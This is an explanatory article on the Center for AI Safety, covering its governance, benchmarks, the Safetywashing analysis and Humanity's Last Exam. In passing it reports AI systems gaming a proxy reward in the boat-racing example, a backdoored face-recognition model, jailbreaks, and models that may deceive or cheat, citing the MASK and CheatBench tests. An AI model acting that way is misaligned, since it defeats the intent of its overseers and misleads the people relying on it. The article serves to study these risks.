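# The Center for AI Safety: its research, compute cluster, teaching and politics

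## What is the Center for AI Safety and who runs it?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a nonprofit organization in San Francisco that studies large-scale risks from artificial intelligence and campaigns to reduce them. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, founded it in 2022 with Oliver Zhang and still directs it. Outside the field, CAIS is best known for a one-sentence statement of May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Machine-learning researchers are more likely to know CAIS for the tests its staff have written for AI models.

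The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) describes its work as research, field-building and advocacy. Most of the research involves measuring what AI systems know and how they behave, or finding ways to change that behavior. Field-building means increasing the number, skill and resources of people in AI safety. CAIS runs courses and fellowships, and lets outside researchers use its compute cluster for free. It says in *Field Building Projects* that it does this because the problem is too big for any single laboratory. Advocacy covers public statements, advice to officials and, through a separate body, lobbying.

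### The charity and the lobbying body

That separate body exists because American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do. The Center for AI Safety (2025) notes in its terms of use that CAIS itself is a 501(c)(3), which is a charity under the US tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In exchange, the organization must stay out of election campaigns and keep lobbying to a minor share of what it does. A charity that wants a firmer rule can opt into a sliding scale of permitted lobbying expenses, which tops out at $1 million a year. Lobbying here means pressing legislators for or against specific legislation, or urging the public to press them. A charity can therefore publish research on AI policy, or a warning about extinction that backs no bill, without using any of its lobbying allowance.

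The Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the CAIS Action Fund) is a 501(c)(4), the tax status for civic leagues and social welfare organizations. It may lobby without limit for its stated purpose, and it may back candidates if that is not its main activity. Its donors get no tax deduction, but they can stay anonymous. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticizes this kind of anonymity at another AI group. Charities can usually keep their donors' names from the public too, but they cannot spend the money on elections, which is why the phrase "dark money" is associated with 501(c)(4)s.

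Cause IQ, a database of nonprofit filings, dates the Action Fund to July 2023 and lists Hendrycks as its unpaid president in that year's filing. Varun Krovi, a former chief of staff on Capitol Hill, is its executive director, according to the CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team*. The two bodies share some leaders but describe their aims differently. CAIS writes about "societal-scale risks", while the CAIS Action Fund uses language that is plainly easier to sell in Congress, promoting policies that "maintain U.S. leadership in AI" and guard against threats to national security.

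### How a language model works

Most of the research at CAIS now concerns language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write a reply, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, does the calculation. The adjustable numbers in that chain are the model's weights, and a large model has many billions of them.

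Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The training program feeds the network a passage from an enormous collection of text and checks what probability, *p*, the network gave to the token that really came next. It turns this into a penalty, or loss, *L* = −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the program moves every weight *w* a small step downhill:

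*w* → *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where η sets the size of the step. Repeated over trillions of tokens, this procedure (gradient descent) produces a network that can continue almost any text plausibly, and along the way the network picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. It also picks up whatever else helps with prediction, including things its makers would prefer it not to know.

Activations are the numbers the network computes from an input while producing an answer. If a user asks for the capital of France and then the capital of Peru, the weights stay the same but the activations differ. The pattern of activations is the network's representation of the input. Several CAIS projects try to read concepts from these patterns or alter them.

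Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and refuses some of them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can also use it to remove the refusals.

Hendrycks became known for his work on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. On a multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question, random guessing earns 25%, so a score of 27% is barely better than guessing, while 90% is far better.

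### From Berkeley to CAIS

Hendrycks grew up in Marshfield, Missouri, and earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Chicago in 2018 and a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley in 2022. His early papers are about how neural networks fail, at first mostly networks that classify images. In 2016 he and Kevin Gimpel showed that the probability a network gives its top answer tends to be lower when the answer is wrong or the input is unlike anything in the training data, so a low probability can serve as a rough warning. In 2019 he and Thomas Dietterich added noise, blur, snow and other common kinds of damage to standard test photographs, at several levels of severity, and measured how far accuracy fell. A later paper that year collected unaltered photographs that classifiers got wrong.

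He then turned to language. In September 2020 Hendrycks and several colleagues released MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. MATH followed in 2021, with 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions, for which the model has to produce the answer itself. Both became standard benchmarks across the industry. They measure general capabilities and have no direct connection with safety. In the same period he also worked on tests of moral judgment, including a 2020 dataset on shared human values.

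By the time CAIS opened, its founder, Dan Hendrycks, already had a research program and a circle of coauthors. The paper list in the center's *CAIS AI Safety Research* begins in 2016, six years before CAIS existed, though it leaves out MMLU and MATH. A 2023 Time profile described an organization of more than a dozen employees whose founder split his days between doing research, bringing others into it, and informing policymakers and the public. By then Hendrycks was also safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI.

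### The 2021 problem list

The nearest thing to a founding document is *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a paper that Hendrycks wrote while still a student, with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. It lists problems that they considered ready for research and defines ML (machine learning) safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme events.

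Their case for starting early rests partly on engineering history. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. They also point to the internet, whose designers gave no thought to security, an omission that decades of patches have not made up for. They also thought that habits from ordinary software would not carry over to neural networks. A programmer can find and fix the faulty line in a conventional program, but a network's behavior comes from learned weights that nobody can read in that way, and a short patch cannot make them free of errors.

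The list has four headings.

**Robustness** is the ability to withstand unusual events and deliberate attacks. A self-driving car has to recognize stop signs that are tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED panel, and ignore one printed on a shirt. Each case is rare, but there are endlessly many, and a single mistake can kill someone.

**Monitoring** means detecting hazards, including ones inside the model. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a face-recognition system that controls entry to a building and works properly on almost everyone, but an attacker has tampered with its training so that it admits anyone wearing a certain piece of jewelry. Ordinary testing would almost never reveal this, because the testers do not know which piece to try.

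**Alignment** is the problem of building models that represent human values and pursue them safely. Values are hard to write down, so designers give a system a measurable stand-in, and the system may maximize the stand-in at the expense of what they wanted. One program playing a boat-racing game never finished the race but earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats.

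**Systemic safety** concerns the surroundings in which people use AI. A well-behaved model is still dangerous if an intruder can take over the computer it runs on, so the paper proposed using machine learning to find and patch insecure code. It also proposed developing models that forecast events, to help institutions make better decisions.

The list's headings are so broad that nearly any safety paper would fit under one of them, so a loose match is little evidence that the list shaped CAIS's later work. Some of the detailed suggestions are better evidence. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" proposed teaching models to forget dangerous capabilities, and warned that it might be hard to tell whether a capability was gone or only hidden. In 2024 CAIS researchers and many collaborators published a benchmark of hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it, and the same difficulty came up. The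 2021 paper also called for tests of whether a model asserts what it believes, which is the subject of a 2025 CAIS honesty benchmark. The evidence is weaker for systemic safety. CAIS lists one technical paper on forecasting, from 2022, and none devoted to patching code.

Advocacy is nearly absent from the list. The paper calls policy work "integral to safe deployment" but leaves it aside because it is written for technical researchers. It does argue that competition pushes companies to cut corners and that lobbying may obstruct regulation, but that regulators can set higher and less intrusive standards if researchers have safety methods ready. On that view, a good benchmark or defense is also a contribution to politics, because it gives regulators something definite to require.

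### The people and the main dates

The same few people appear on many of the papers. Mantas Mazeika has written with Hendrycks since 2018, and Steven Basart and Andy Zou have since 2019. All three coauthored MMLU. Long Phan and Richard Ren appear from 2023, and Adam Khoja and Alice Gatti from 2024. The number of authors on a paper doesn't reliably show the size of CAIS's staff, because many authors work elsewhere, such as the Berkeley professor Dawn Song and staff of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers.

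| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | Hendrycks and colleagues release MMLU |
| September 2021 | *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* appears |
| 2022 | Hendrycks finishes his doctorate; he and Oliver Zhang found CAIS |
| May 2023 | CAIS publishes the statement on extinction risk |
| July 2023 | The CAIS Action Fund forms; Musk launches xAI |
| October 2023 | Zou and colleagues publish the paper on representation engineering, a way to read and change concepts inside a network |
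| March 2024 | The WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge appears |
| July 2024 | CAIS lists its paper on circuit breakers, a defense against misuse |
| January 2025 | CAIS and Scale AI release Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge |
| March 2025 | Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang publish *Superintelligence Strategy*, on AI and national security |
| June 2026 | Devin Kim becomes president; CAIS sets up the Frontier Security Institute |
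| September 2026 | CheatBench, a test of cheating by AI agents, appears |
| November 2026 | CAIS campaigns against Anthropic's safety claims; Hendrycks calls for a pause |

In June 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) put Kim in charge of research and organizational strategy, with Hendrycks as executive director. Kim had led work at xAI on the tools for post-training (the fine-tuning stage) of its Grok models, and before that was an engineer at Scale AI. It is unclear how much authority moved in practice. Hendrycks is still the last author on CheatBench, the position that usually marks the senior researcher, and Kim is not among its authors. Later that month, the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced that Phil Lau, formerly of Google, would run operations, and noted that Rochelle Nadhiri had recently become head of public engagement.

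The Frontier Security Institute gives CAIS a base in Washington. Its leader, Isaac Harris, spent 23 years in the US Navy and later advised the secretary of defense on China and technology security. The institute aims to help the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress understand, use and secure the most advanced AI systems. This work differs from the academic robustness tests of 2019, but concern about institutions handling AI badly was already part of systemic safety in 2021.

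In November the advocacy became much more confrontational. On November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced that CAIS had "joined" a coalition behind a statement accusing the company of using its reputation for safety to win money and power. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the CAIS newsletter, *AISN #86*, that CAIS had led the statement, which implies much more responsibility for it than joining does.

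On the same Wednesday, at the DealBook Summit in New York, Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest AI training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as those that predict protein structures. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports him saying that he used to favor narrow technical rules, but AI companies had blocked them for years and he now thought "a more blunt intervention" was necessary. In 2021 he and his coauthors had hoped that ready-made safety methods would make regulation easier to write, but they also warned that lobbying might obstruct it.

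## What does it mean to work on safety without advancing capabilities?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) restricts its own technical research. It states on its research page that it does not pursue work that makes AI safer "as a result of improving a model's underlying general capabilities". General capabilities are what a model can do across many tasks, such as reasoning, coding and recalling facts. Suppose a company trains a larger model that gives fewer wrong answers about drug doses because it knows more medicine. Patients benefit, but under this rule CAIS would leave that work to others. It could still build a filter that catches requests for nerve-agent recipes without changing the model's exam scores.

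Read literally, the wording covers only safety gains that come from a capability gain. It does not rule out a method that makes a model safer and, separately, slightly more capable. CAIS can also still publish tests that only measure what models can do.

### Why the balance matters

The reasoning behind the rule dates from the year CAIS opened. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argued that greater intelligence has mixed effects on safety. A more capable model can foresee the consequences of its actions and avoid accidents, but it can also do more damage if someone gives it a bad goal. They pointed out that a knowledgeable and quick-witted agent is not necessarily honest or kind. CAIS's textbook, the AI Safety Book, later made the same point in *What is differential technological development*, with the example that more capable language models are better at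 avoiding harmful answers but might also be better at deceiving people.

A higher score on a safety test therefore doesn't show that the overall risk has fallen. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with a chart that has general capabilities along the bottom and safety up the side. Two researchers each start from model A. One produces model B, which is safer but no more capable, so it sits directly above A. The other produces model C, which is both safer and more capable, so it sits above A and to the right. The shift to the right is a capability externality, a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of safety research. Model B is clearly an improvement, while model C might be one, depending on what people do with the extra capability.

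Their real example is anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so a researcher can report progress on safety just by training a more accurate classifier. Hendrycks and his coauthor Thomas Woodside noted in 2022 that if the trend continued, even a perfectly accurate classifier would score only about 88% on the usual measure of detection, where guessing scores 50%. Improving beyond that would require methods that raise detection at a given level of accuracy.

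Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to measure how any new method affects both the safety goal and accuracy or some other proxy for general capabilities. A good method improves the balance between safety and capabilities, and the most cautious researchers would aim for no capability gain. Their reason was that plenty of other people were already working on capabilities, not that such work was bad in itself. Some researchers wanted to build stronger models in order to study the dangers of those models. Hendrycks and Mazeika advised them to work on the many neglected problems that exist now and let the rest of the field supply the capabilities.

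The answer depends largely on what counts as a general capability. Hendrycks and Woodside's list includes prediction, planning and reasoning, but also following clear instructions and being helpful. It leaves out specialized skills such as climate modeling. Counting helpfulness as a capability means that much of what companies call alignment work may also advance capabilities, because it trains models on people's ratings of answers, and people prefer answers from smarter models. Hendrycks and Woodside also divide truthfulness, treating correct beliefs as a capability and the reporting of those beliefs honestly and with the right degree of confidence as a matter of safety.

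### A test for safety benchmarks

Arguments like these can go on indefinitely, so Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace them with a statistical test. They titled their paper *Safetywashing*, their term for passing off progress in capabilities as progress in safety.

They began with scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including Hendrycks's own MMLU and MATH. They rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. Then they used principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the weighted sum of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. If *B* is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model, and PC₁ is the list of weights, then

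capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, because a model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others. Llama-3 70B, a fairly strong model at the time, scored 4.58, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

The last step is to check whether the safety benchmark puts the models in the same order as the capability score. Ren and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For *n* models without ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks,

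ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here is an invented example with five models and two capability benchmarks. When there are only two benchmarks and they rise together, the analysis always weights them equally, so a model's capability score is the sum of its two rescaled scores divided by √2.

| Model | Knowledge test | Math test | Capability score (rank) | Truthfulness (rank) | Jailbreak resistance (rank) |
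|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | −1.79 (1) | 35 (1) | 50 (4) |
| B | 40 | 20 | −0.90 (2) | 45 (3) | 20 (1) |
| C | 50 | 20 | −0.40 (3) | 40 (2) | 60 (5) |
| D | 60 | 40 | 0.90 (4) | 60 (4) | 30 (2) |
| E | 70 | 60 | 2.19 (5) | 70 (5) | 40 (3) |

On truthfulness, only B and C change places. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. On resistance to jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its makers trained it to refuse), they add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − 132/120 = −0.1. A company that replaces model C with model D could announce that truthfulness had gone up from 40 to 60 without having done any safety research. Jailbreak resistance would have fallen by half, so the company could not announce an improvement there.

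Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages and treat anything under 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Higher scores on every safety benchmark mean safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability score |
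|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Chat answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Graduate-level science, for research on supervising stronger AI | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks that a program generates | GCG | −28.4% |
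| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ (ambiguous) | −37.3% |
| Ethical conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge of biology | WMDP | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated highly with models' general capabilities. Scores correlated with training compute to a similar degree (83.1% for TruthfulQA, for instance), so a developer could raise many "safety" scores simply by using more compute.

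Sometimes the problem is in the formula. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. If *c* is the model's confidence in its answer and *p* is how often it is right at that confidence, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*)

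Only the first part measures calibration. A model that always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time scores 0 on the first part and 0.24 on the second, while one that always gives 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0 and 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the more accurate model has the better (lower) total. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between Brier scores and accuracy. The correlation between accuracy and the square root of the first part alone was 20.1%.

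Hendrycks's own earlier work did poorly on the test. He was the lead author of ETHICS, which tops the table, and his 2019 collection of unaltered photographs that fooled classifiers had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary image accuracy. These results make it harder to dismiss the test as a way of favoring CAIS's projects, though WMDP, a CAIS benchmark, did pass. The rule is also hard to apply in advance, because a researcher cannot calculate the correlation until the benchmark exists and dozens of models have been tested on it. People had made similar arguments for studying misleading text and jailbreaks, but only the first turned out to track capabilities.

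### Will the correlated problems solve themselves?

The companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, advises leaving highly correlated problems to capabilities researchers, because those problems will shrink as models improve. This advice goes beyond what the data support.

One reader of the post objected that newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training, so a correlation might reflect the success of safety research. If developers started removing hazardous knowledge from their best models, the reader added, the correlation for WMDP would become positive. One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations are not causal and may not last, but defended them as a starting point for deciding which problems will persist. Another reader noted that a correlation does not measure the size of the differences between scores. If five models scored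 between 50.1 and 50.5 in order of capability, the correlation would be perfect, but the difference would be too small to advertise. An author largely conceded this too.

A high correlation can also mean that the benchmark is a poor measure of the thing people are worried about, a possibility the post raises. For example, when the Center for AI Safety released its MASK honesty test in 2025, it reported that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from rising TruthfulQA scores that scale was solving the problem of lying. The correlation is good evidence that a rising score may owe nothing to safety work, but it does little to show that the underlying danger is going away.

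The figures also come from old models, including Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, both from the spring of 2024. The post warned that correlations change as models improve. TruthfulQA scores, for example, were less correlated with capabilities among weaker models, and the post predicted a similar shift for sycophancy.

### Safety work that also makes better products

In a January 2023 interview, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that capabilities and alignment are "almost the same thing" and that progress on each had helped the other (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*).

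Paul Christiano, who had helped develop training from human feedback at OpenAI, disagreed. He thought what matters is how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of capability, and that getting there sooner doesn't help. But he thought it would be a bad idea to avoid all safety work that also advances capabilities. Robustness and human feedback make products more useful, and researchers who gave them up would lose realistic approaches to safety in return for a small delay. He preferred ten units of safety progress with one unit of capability progress to one unit of safety progress with no capability progress. He roughly guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored whether their work advanced capabilities, they would speed up the field by less than 1%.

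Hendrycks replied that he was concerned with general capabilities, not with whether safety work makes a product more valuable. A model that resists attacks may sell better without being any smarter. He agreed that results should be judged by the balance of safety against capabilities, but thought this balance was a poor guide to everyday decisions. Researchers under competitive pressure can nearly always persuade themselves that their own capability gains are worth it, so he wanted them to minimize their effect on general capabilities, which they can measure. His main example was InstructGPT, a model that an alignment team at OpenAI had trained with human feedback. He believed it had led to ChatGPT arriving much sooner and had drawn Google into a race. Christiano put more of the blame on OpenAI's decision to offer ChatGPT free to everyone, since Anthropic had trained a similar assistant and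 used it quietly for research.

Christiano also met opposition from people who worried more about small effects than he did. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that when progress is exponential, a slight early speedup has large effects later. If every alignment researcher dismissed their own contribution to the speedup as marginal, the contributions would soon add up.

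Christiano called his estimate a rough argument and Hendrycks did not offer one, so the case for a strict rule depends mostly on how much one trusts researchers to judge their own work. A strict rule can also exclude work that prevents harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues for judging all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits, without arbitrary distinctions between them. To exclude a method by that standard, CAIS would need to show that the method's capability gains are likely to do more harm than its safety gains prevent, not just that it produces both.

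### Do capability benchmarks break the rule?

CAIS publishes the rule on the same page as a list of its papers, three of which it labels "Capability Benchmark": Humanity's Last Exam, a puzzle test called EnigmaEval, and the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much paid remote work AI can do. These papers don't break the rule as worded, because a test doesn't improve any model and CAIS doesn't present higher scores on these tests as gains in safety.

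A very hard exam may still conflict with the purpose of the rule. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote in 2022 that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and "spur large community research efforts". Ren and colleagues, most of them at CAIS, described a benchmark as an implicit competition among developers. If they are right, such an exam gives developers a target, and any resulting speedup is a capability externality.

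*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, which came out some months before Humanity's Last Exam, contains the best defense of the exam in CAIS's own writing. It distinguishes "hill-climbing" benchmarks, on which researchers try to raise scores, from "diagnostic" benchmarks, which show whether models have reached some threshold of capability. Ren and colleagues note that such information can guide policy. A government that wants to know when AI can do expert work needs a test that current models fail.

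A benchmark's creators can't control how developers use it. Ren and colleagues made this point about other researchers' benchmarks, including BBQ, which tests for bias. BBQ has a second set of questions in which the text supplies the answer, and its creators included them only for comparison. Google DeepMind still reported results on that set as a safety metric for its Gemma models, although the correlation with capabilities was 76.8%. Ren and colleagues concluded that norms about how to use a benchmark are weak and easy to ignore. The same applies to a norm that developers should use Humanity's Last Exam to measure their models and not as a target.

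A better argument for CAIS is that its own test for safetywashing can't work without capability benchmarks. Once every leading model scores near the top of MMLU and the other 11 benchmarks, the capability score no longer separates them, and nobody can tell whether a new safety benchmark measures anything different. Someone therefore has to keep writing harder tests. It doesn't have to be a safety organization, and by the 2022 reasoning, safety researchers should leave work to others if others will do it anyway. But if others would write the tests anyway, CAIS also does little to speed up the field by writing them first.

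## Why does the Center build benchmarks, and what have they changed?

CAIS explains why it builds benchmarks in *Devising ML Metrics*, a guide that Hendrycks wrote with help from Thomas Woodside. The guide begins with the sentence "Metrics drive the ML field." On this view, anyone who wants to influence machine learning, or to make a neglected topic popular, has to supply a metric that rises when researchers make progress.

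*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a simple contest in which researchers split the data into a training set and a test set, do anything they like with the training set, and rank the models on the test set. A researcher who beats the top score has a result that strangers understand at once. A problem with no test offers no such reward, however important it is. Whoever creates a popular test can therefore affect what thousands of people work on without employing them, which is attractive to an organization as small as CAIS.

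Most benchmarks never become popular. Hendrycks thinks this is because the conditions for success multiply, so one bad flaw, such as being tedious to run, can make a benchmark fail despite its merits. Researchers also prefer tests that other researchers already use. Much of his advice is therefore about convenience. He says a benchmark should have one headline number, even if it covers very different skills. Scores should start low, because people lose interest in a test on which models already get 90%. It should not need frequent updates, which make old and new results hard to compare. It should not rely on human judges, because they are expensive and because he thinks needing them suggests the designers haven't worked out what good performance is.

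He also recommends a few thousand test questions, enough to detect an improvement of one percentage point. The reason is sampling error. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error of a 50% score is 1 percentage point with 2,500 questions and 3.2 points with 240, the sizes of CAIS's two best-known recent benchmarks.

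### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024 the leading models scored around 90% on Hendrycks's earlier test, MMLU, so it no longer distinguished between them. That September, CAIS and Scale AI, a company that Hendrycks also advises, asked the public for harder questions. The Center for AI Safety's *Field Building* page invited people to submit something they knew that would stump current AI systems. The resulting test, Humanity's Last Exam, came out in January 2025 and now has 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors. About two-fifths are mathematics, and the rest cover subjects from medicine to classics. The University of Sydney (2026) gives two examples: translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone, and counting the paired tendons that a particular bone supports in a hummingbird.

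Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) offered $500,000 in prizes for questions to include in *Humanity's Last Exam*, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question was accepted could also become a coauthor of the paper.

A contributor had to supply a question, a short answer that a computer could check, and an explanation. The submission site put the question to several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. On multiple-choice questions, which models can guess, they had to do worse on average than chance. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 passed this screening. Reviewers with graduate training rated those questions and suggested changes, and the organizers and a smaller group of reviewers made the final choice. They kept some questions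 private so they could tell if a model had merely learned the public ones.

The first public version had 3,000 questions. The organizers cut it to 2,500 that spring, after paying the public to find errors and removing questions that a web search could answer.

They asked each model for an answer and for its confidence in that answer, from 0% to 100%. Another model compared the answers with the key. These are the first scores on the 2,500 questions:

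| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | 8.5% | 73% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 13.4% | 80% |

The organizers calculated the calibration error by grouping a model's answers by confidence, measuring the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and taking the root mean square of the gaps. GPT-4o's error of 89% means that it was typically about 90% sure of answers that were nearly all wrong.

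Both columns look worse than they would on an ordinary exam. The organizers had removed questions that models could answer, so the models used in the filter were guaranteed to score near zero, and similar models were likely to. A model that is right nine times out of ten when it gives 90% confidence on everyday questions could still look wildly overconfident on questions selected because it got them wrong. The calibration figures do show that the models rarely recognized when they were likely to get an obscure question wrong. The accuracy figures are a very poor measure of how much the models knew in January 2025 and are more useful as a baseline for later models.

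### The disputed answers

The filter also let through questions whose official answers were wrong, because a model that gave the right answer counted as stumped. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, nearly all of those 2,100 would pass the filter and make up about 16% of the 13,000 that reached the reviewers. The reviewers could not be relied on to catch these errors, because the organizers had told them not to check an explanation in full if that would take more than about five minutes.

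FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, found some of the chemistry and biology questions puzzling and audited them in July 2025. The audit combined an AI search of the literature with review by human experts, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* quotes FutureHouse's finding that peer-reviewed research directly conflicted with the official answers to 29% of the text-only questions in those subjects, give or take 3.7 points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting about a millisecond, and chemists expect it would be neither noble nor a gas. FutureHouse blamed the incentives,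 since the contest paid people for questions that models got wrong.

The organizers ran their own checks and added the results to the paper. Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the official answers in the public set, and with about 18% in a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions. They attributed much of the gap between 18% and 29% to differences in method. They had used several reviewers per question, and the share rose from 18% to 25% when they counted a question as disputed if even one expert objected.

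Experts can disagree without the answer being wrong. Readers of *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* argued about what snakeflies in New Zealand eat. One said that nobody had ever found a snakefly there. Another cited an encyclopedia of insects, which said that people had introduced them more than a century ago but they had died out. Even so, the organizers' own lower figure is high for an exam promoted as having one clear, checkable answer to each question. FutureHouse released a smaller set of vetted questions, HLE Bio/Chem Gold. The organizers announced HLE-Rolling, a separate version that they would keep correcting and extending. Leaving the original fixed keeps old scores comparable, as Hendrycks's guide recommends, but it also leaves known errors in the version people quote.

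### Is the exam saturated?

The organizers thought in early 2025 that models might pass 50% by the end of that year, and they were roughly right. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, which collects published scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.1% in February 2026. Its highest score is 64.7%, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April, and Claude Fable 5 scored 64.5% in June. The developers reported these scores, and the models could use tools such as web search. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranks Fable 5 first at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second at 54.9% on its *All evaluations* page. Those figures are months old, and newer models have probably passed them.

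The leading models scored around 65%, so the exam was not saturated. But if experts reject 15% of the official answers, a model that always agreed with the experts would score about 85%, which left the leaders perhaps 20 points to gain rather than 35. The exam was also becoming less able to rank the best models. The standard error at 55% is about 1 point, so the 0.6-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 could easily be chance.

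Phan and colleagues had warned that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with known answers, but not an ability to do research. It also would not show that a model could do a job.

### The Remote Labor Index

The next large benchmark from CAIS and Scale AI, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), tests AI agents on 240 paid freelance projects that people had already completed. These agents are models that can run programs and work through a task in many steps. The projects include product designs, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis.

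The team hired 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. It added some projects from elsewhere. Each project has a written brief, the client's input files and the professional's finished product. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and all 240 had cost $143,991 in total. The team published 10 projects and kept the other 230 private so that developers could not train on them.

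An agent gets the brief and the files. Three people independently compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The majority decides, and the automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. The team first tried detailed checklists for each project, but a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or 6 of 240. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each succeeded on 2.1%, GPT-5 on 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8%. Clients had paid people a total of $1,720 for the projects Manus completed successfully. The judges found that 45.6% of the agents' work was of poor quality, 35.7% had missing parts and 17.6% included corrupted or empty files. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The agents succeeded mostly on projects involving sound,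 images, writing and code for interactive charts.

Mazeika and colleagues say that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. Better evidence comes from a separate comparison, in which judges saw the work of two agents side by side and could pick either one or call it even. They agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance, and rarely picked opposite winners.

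### From 2.5% to 15.8%

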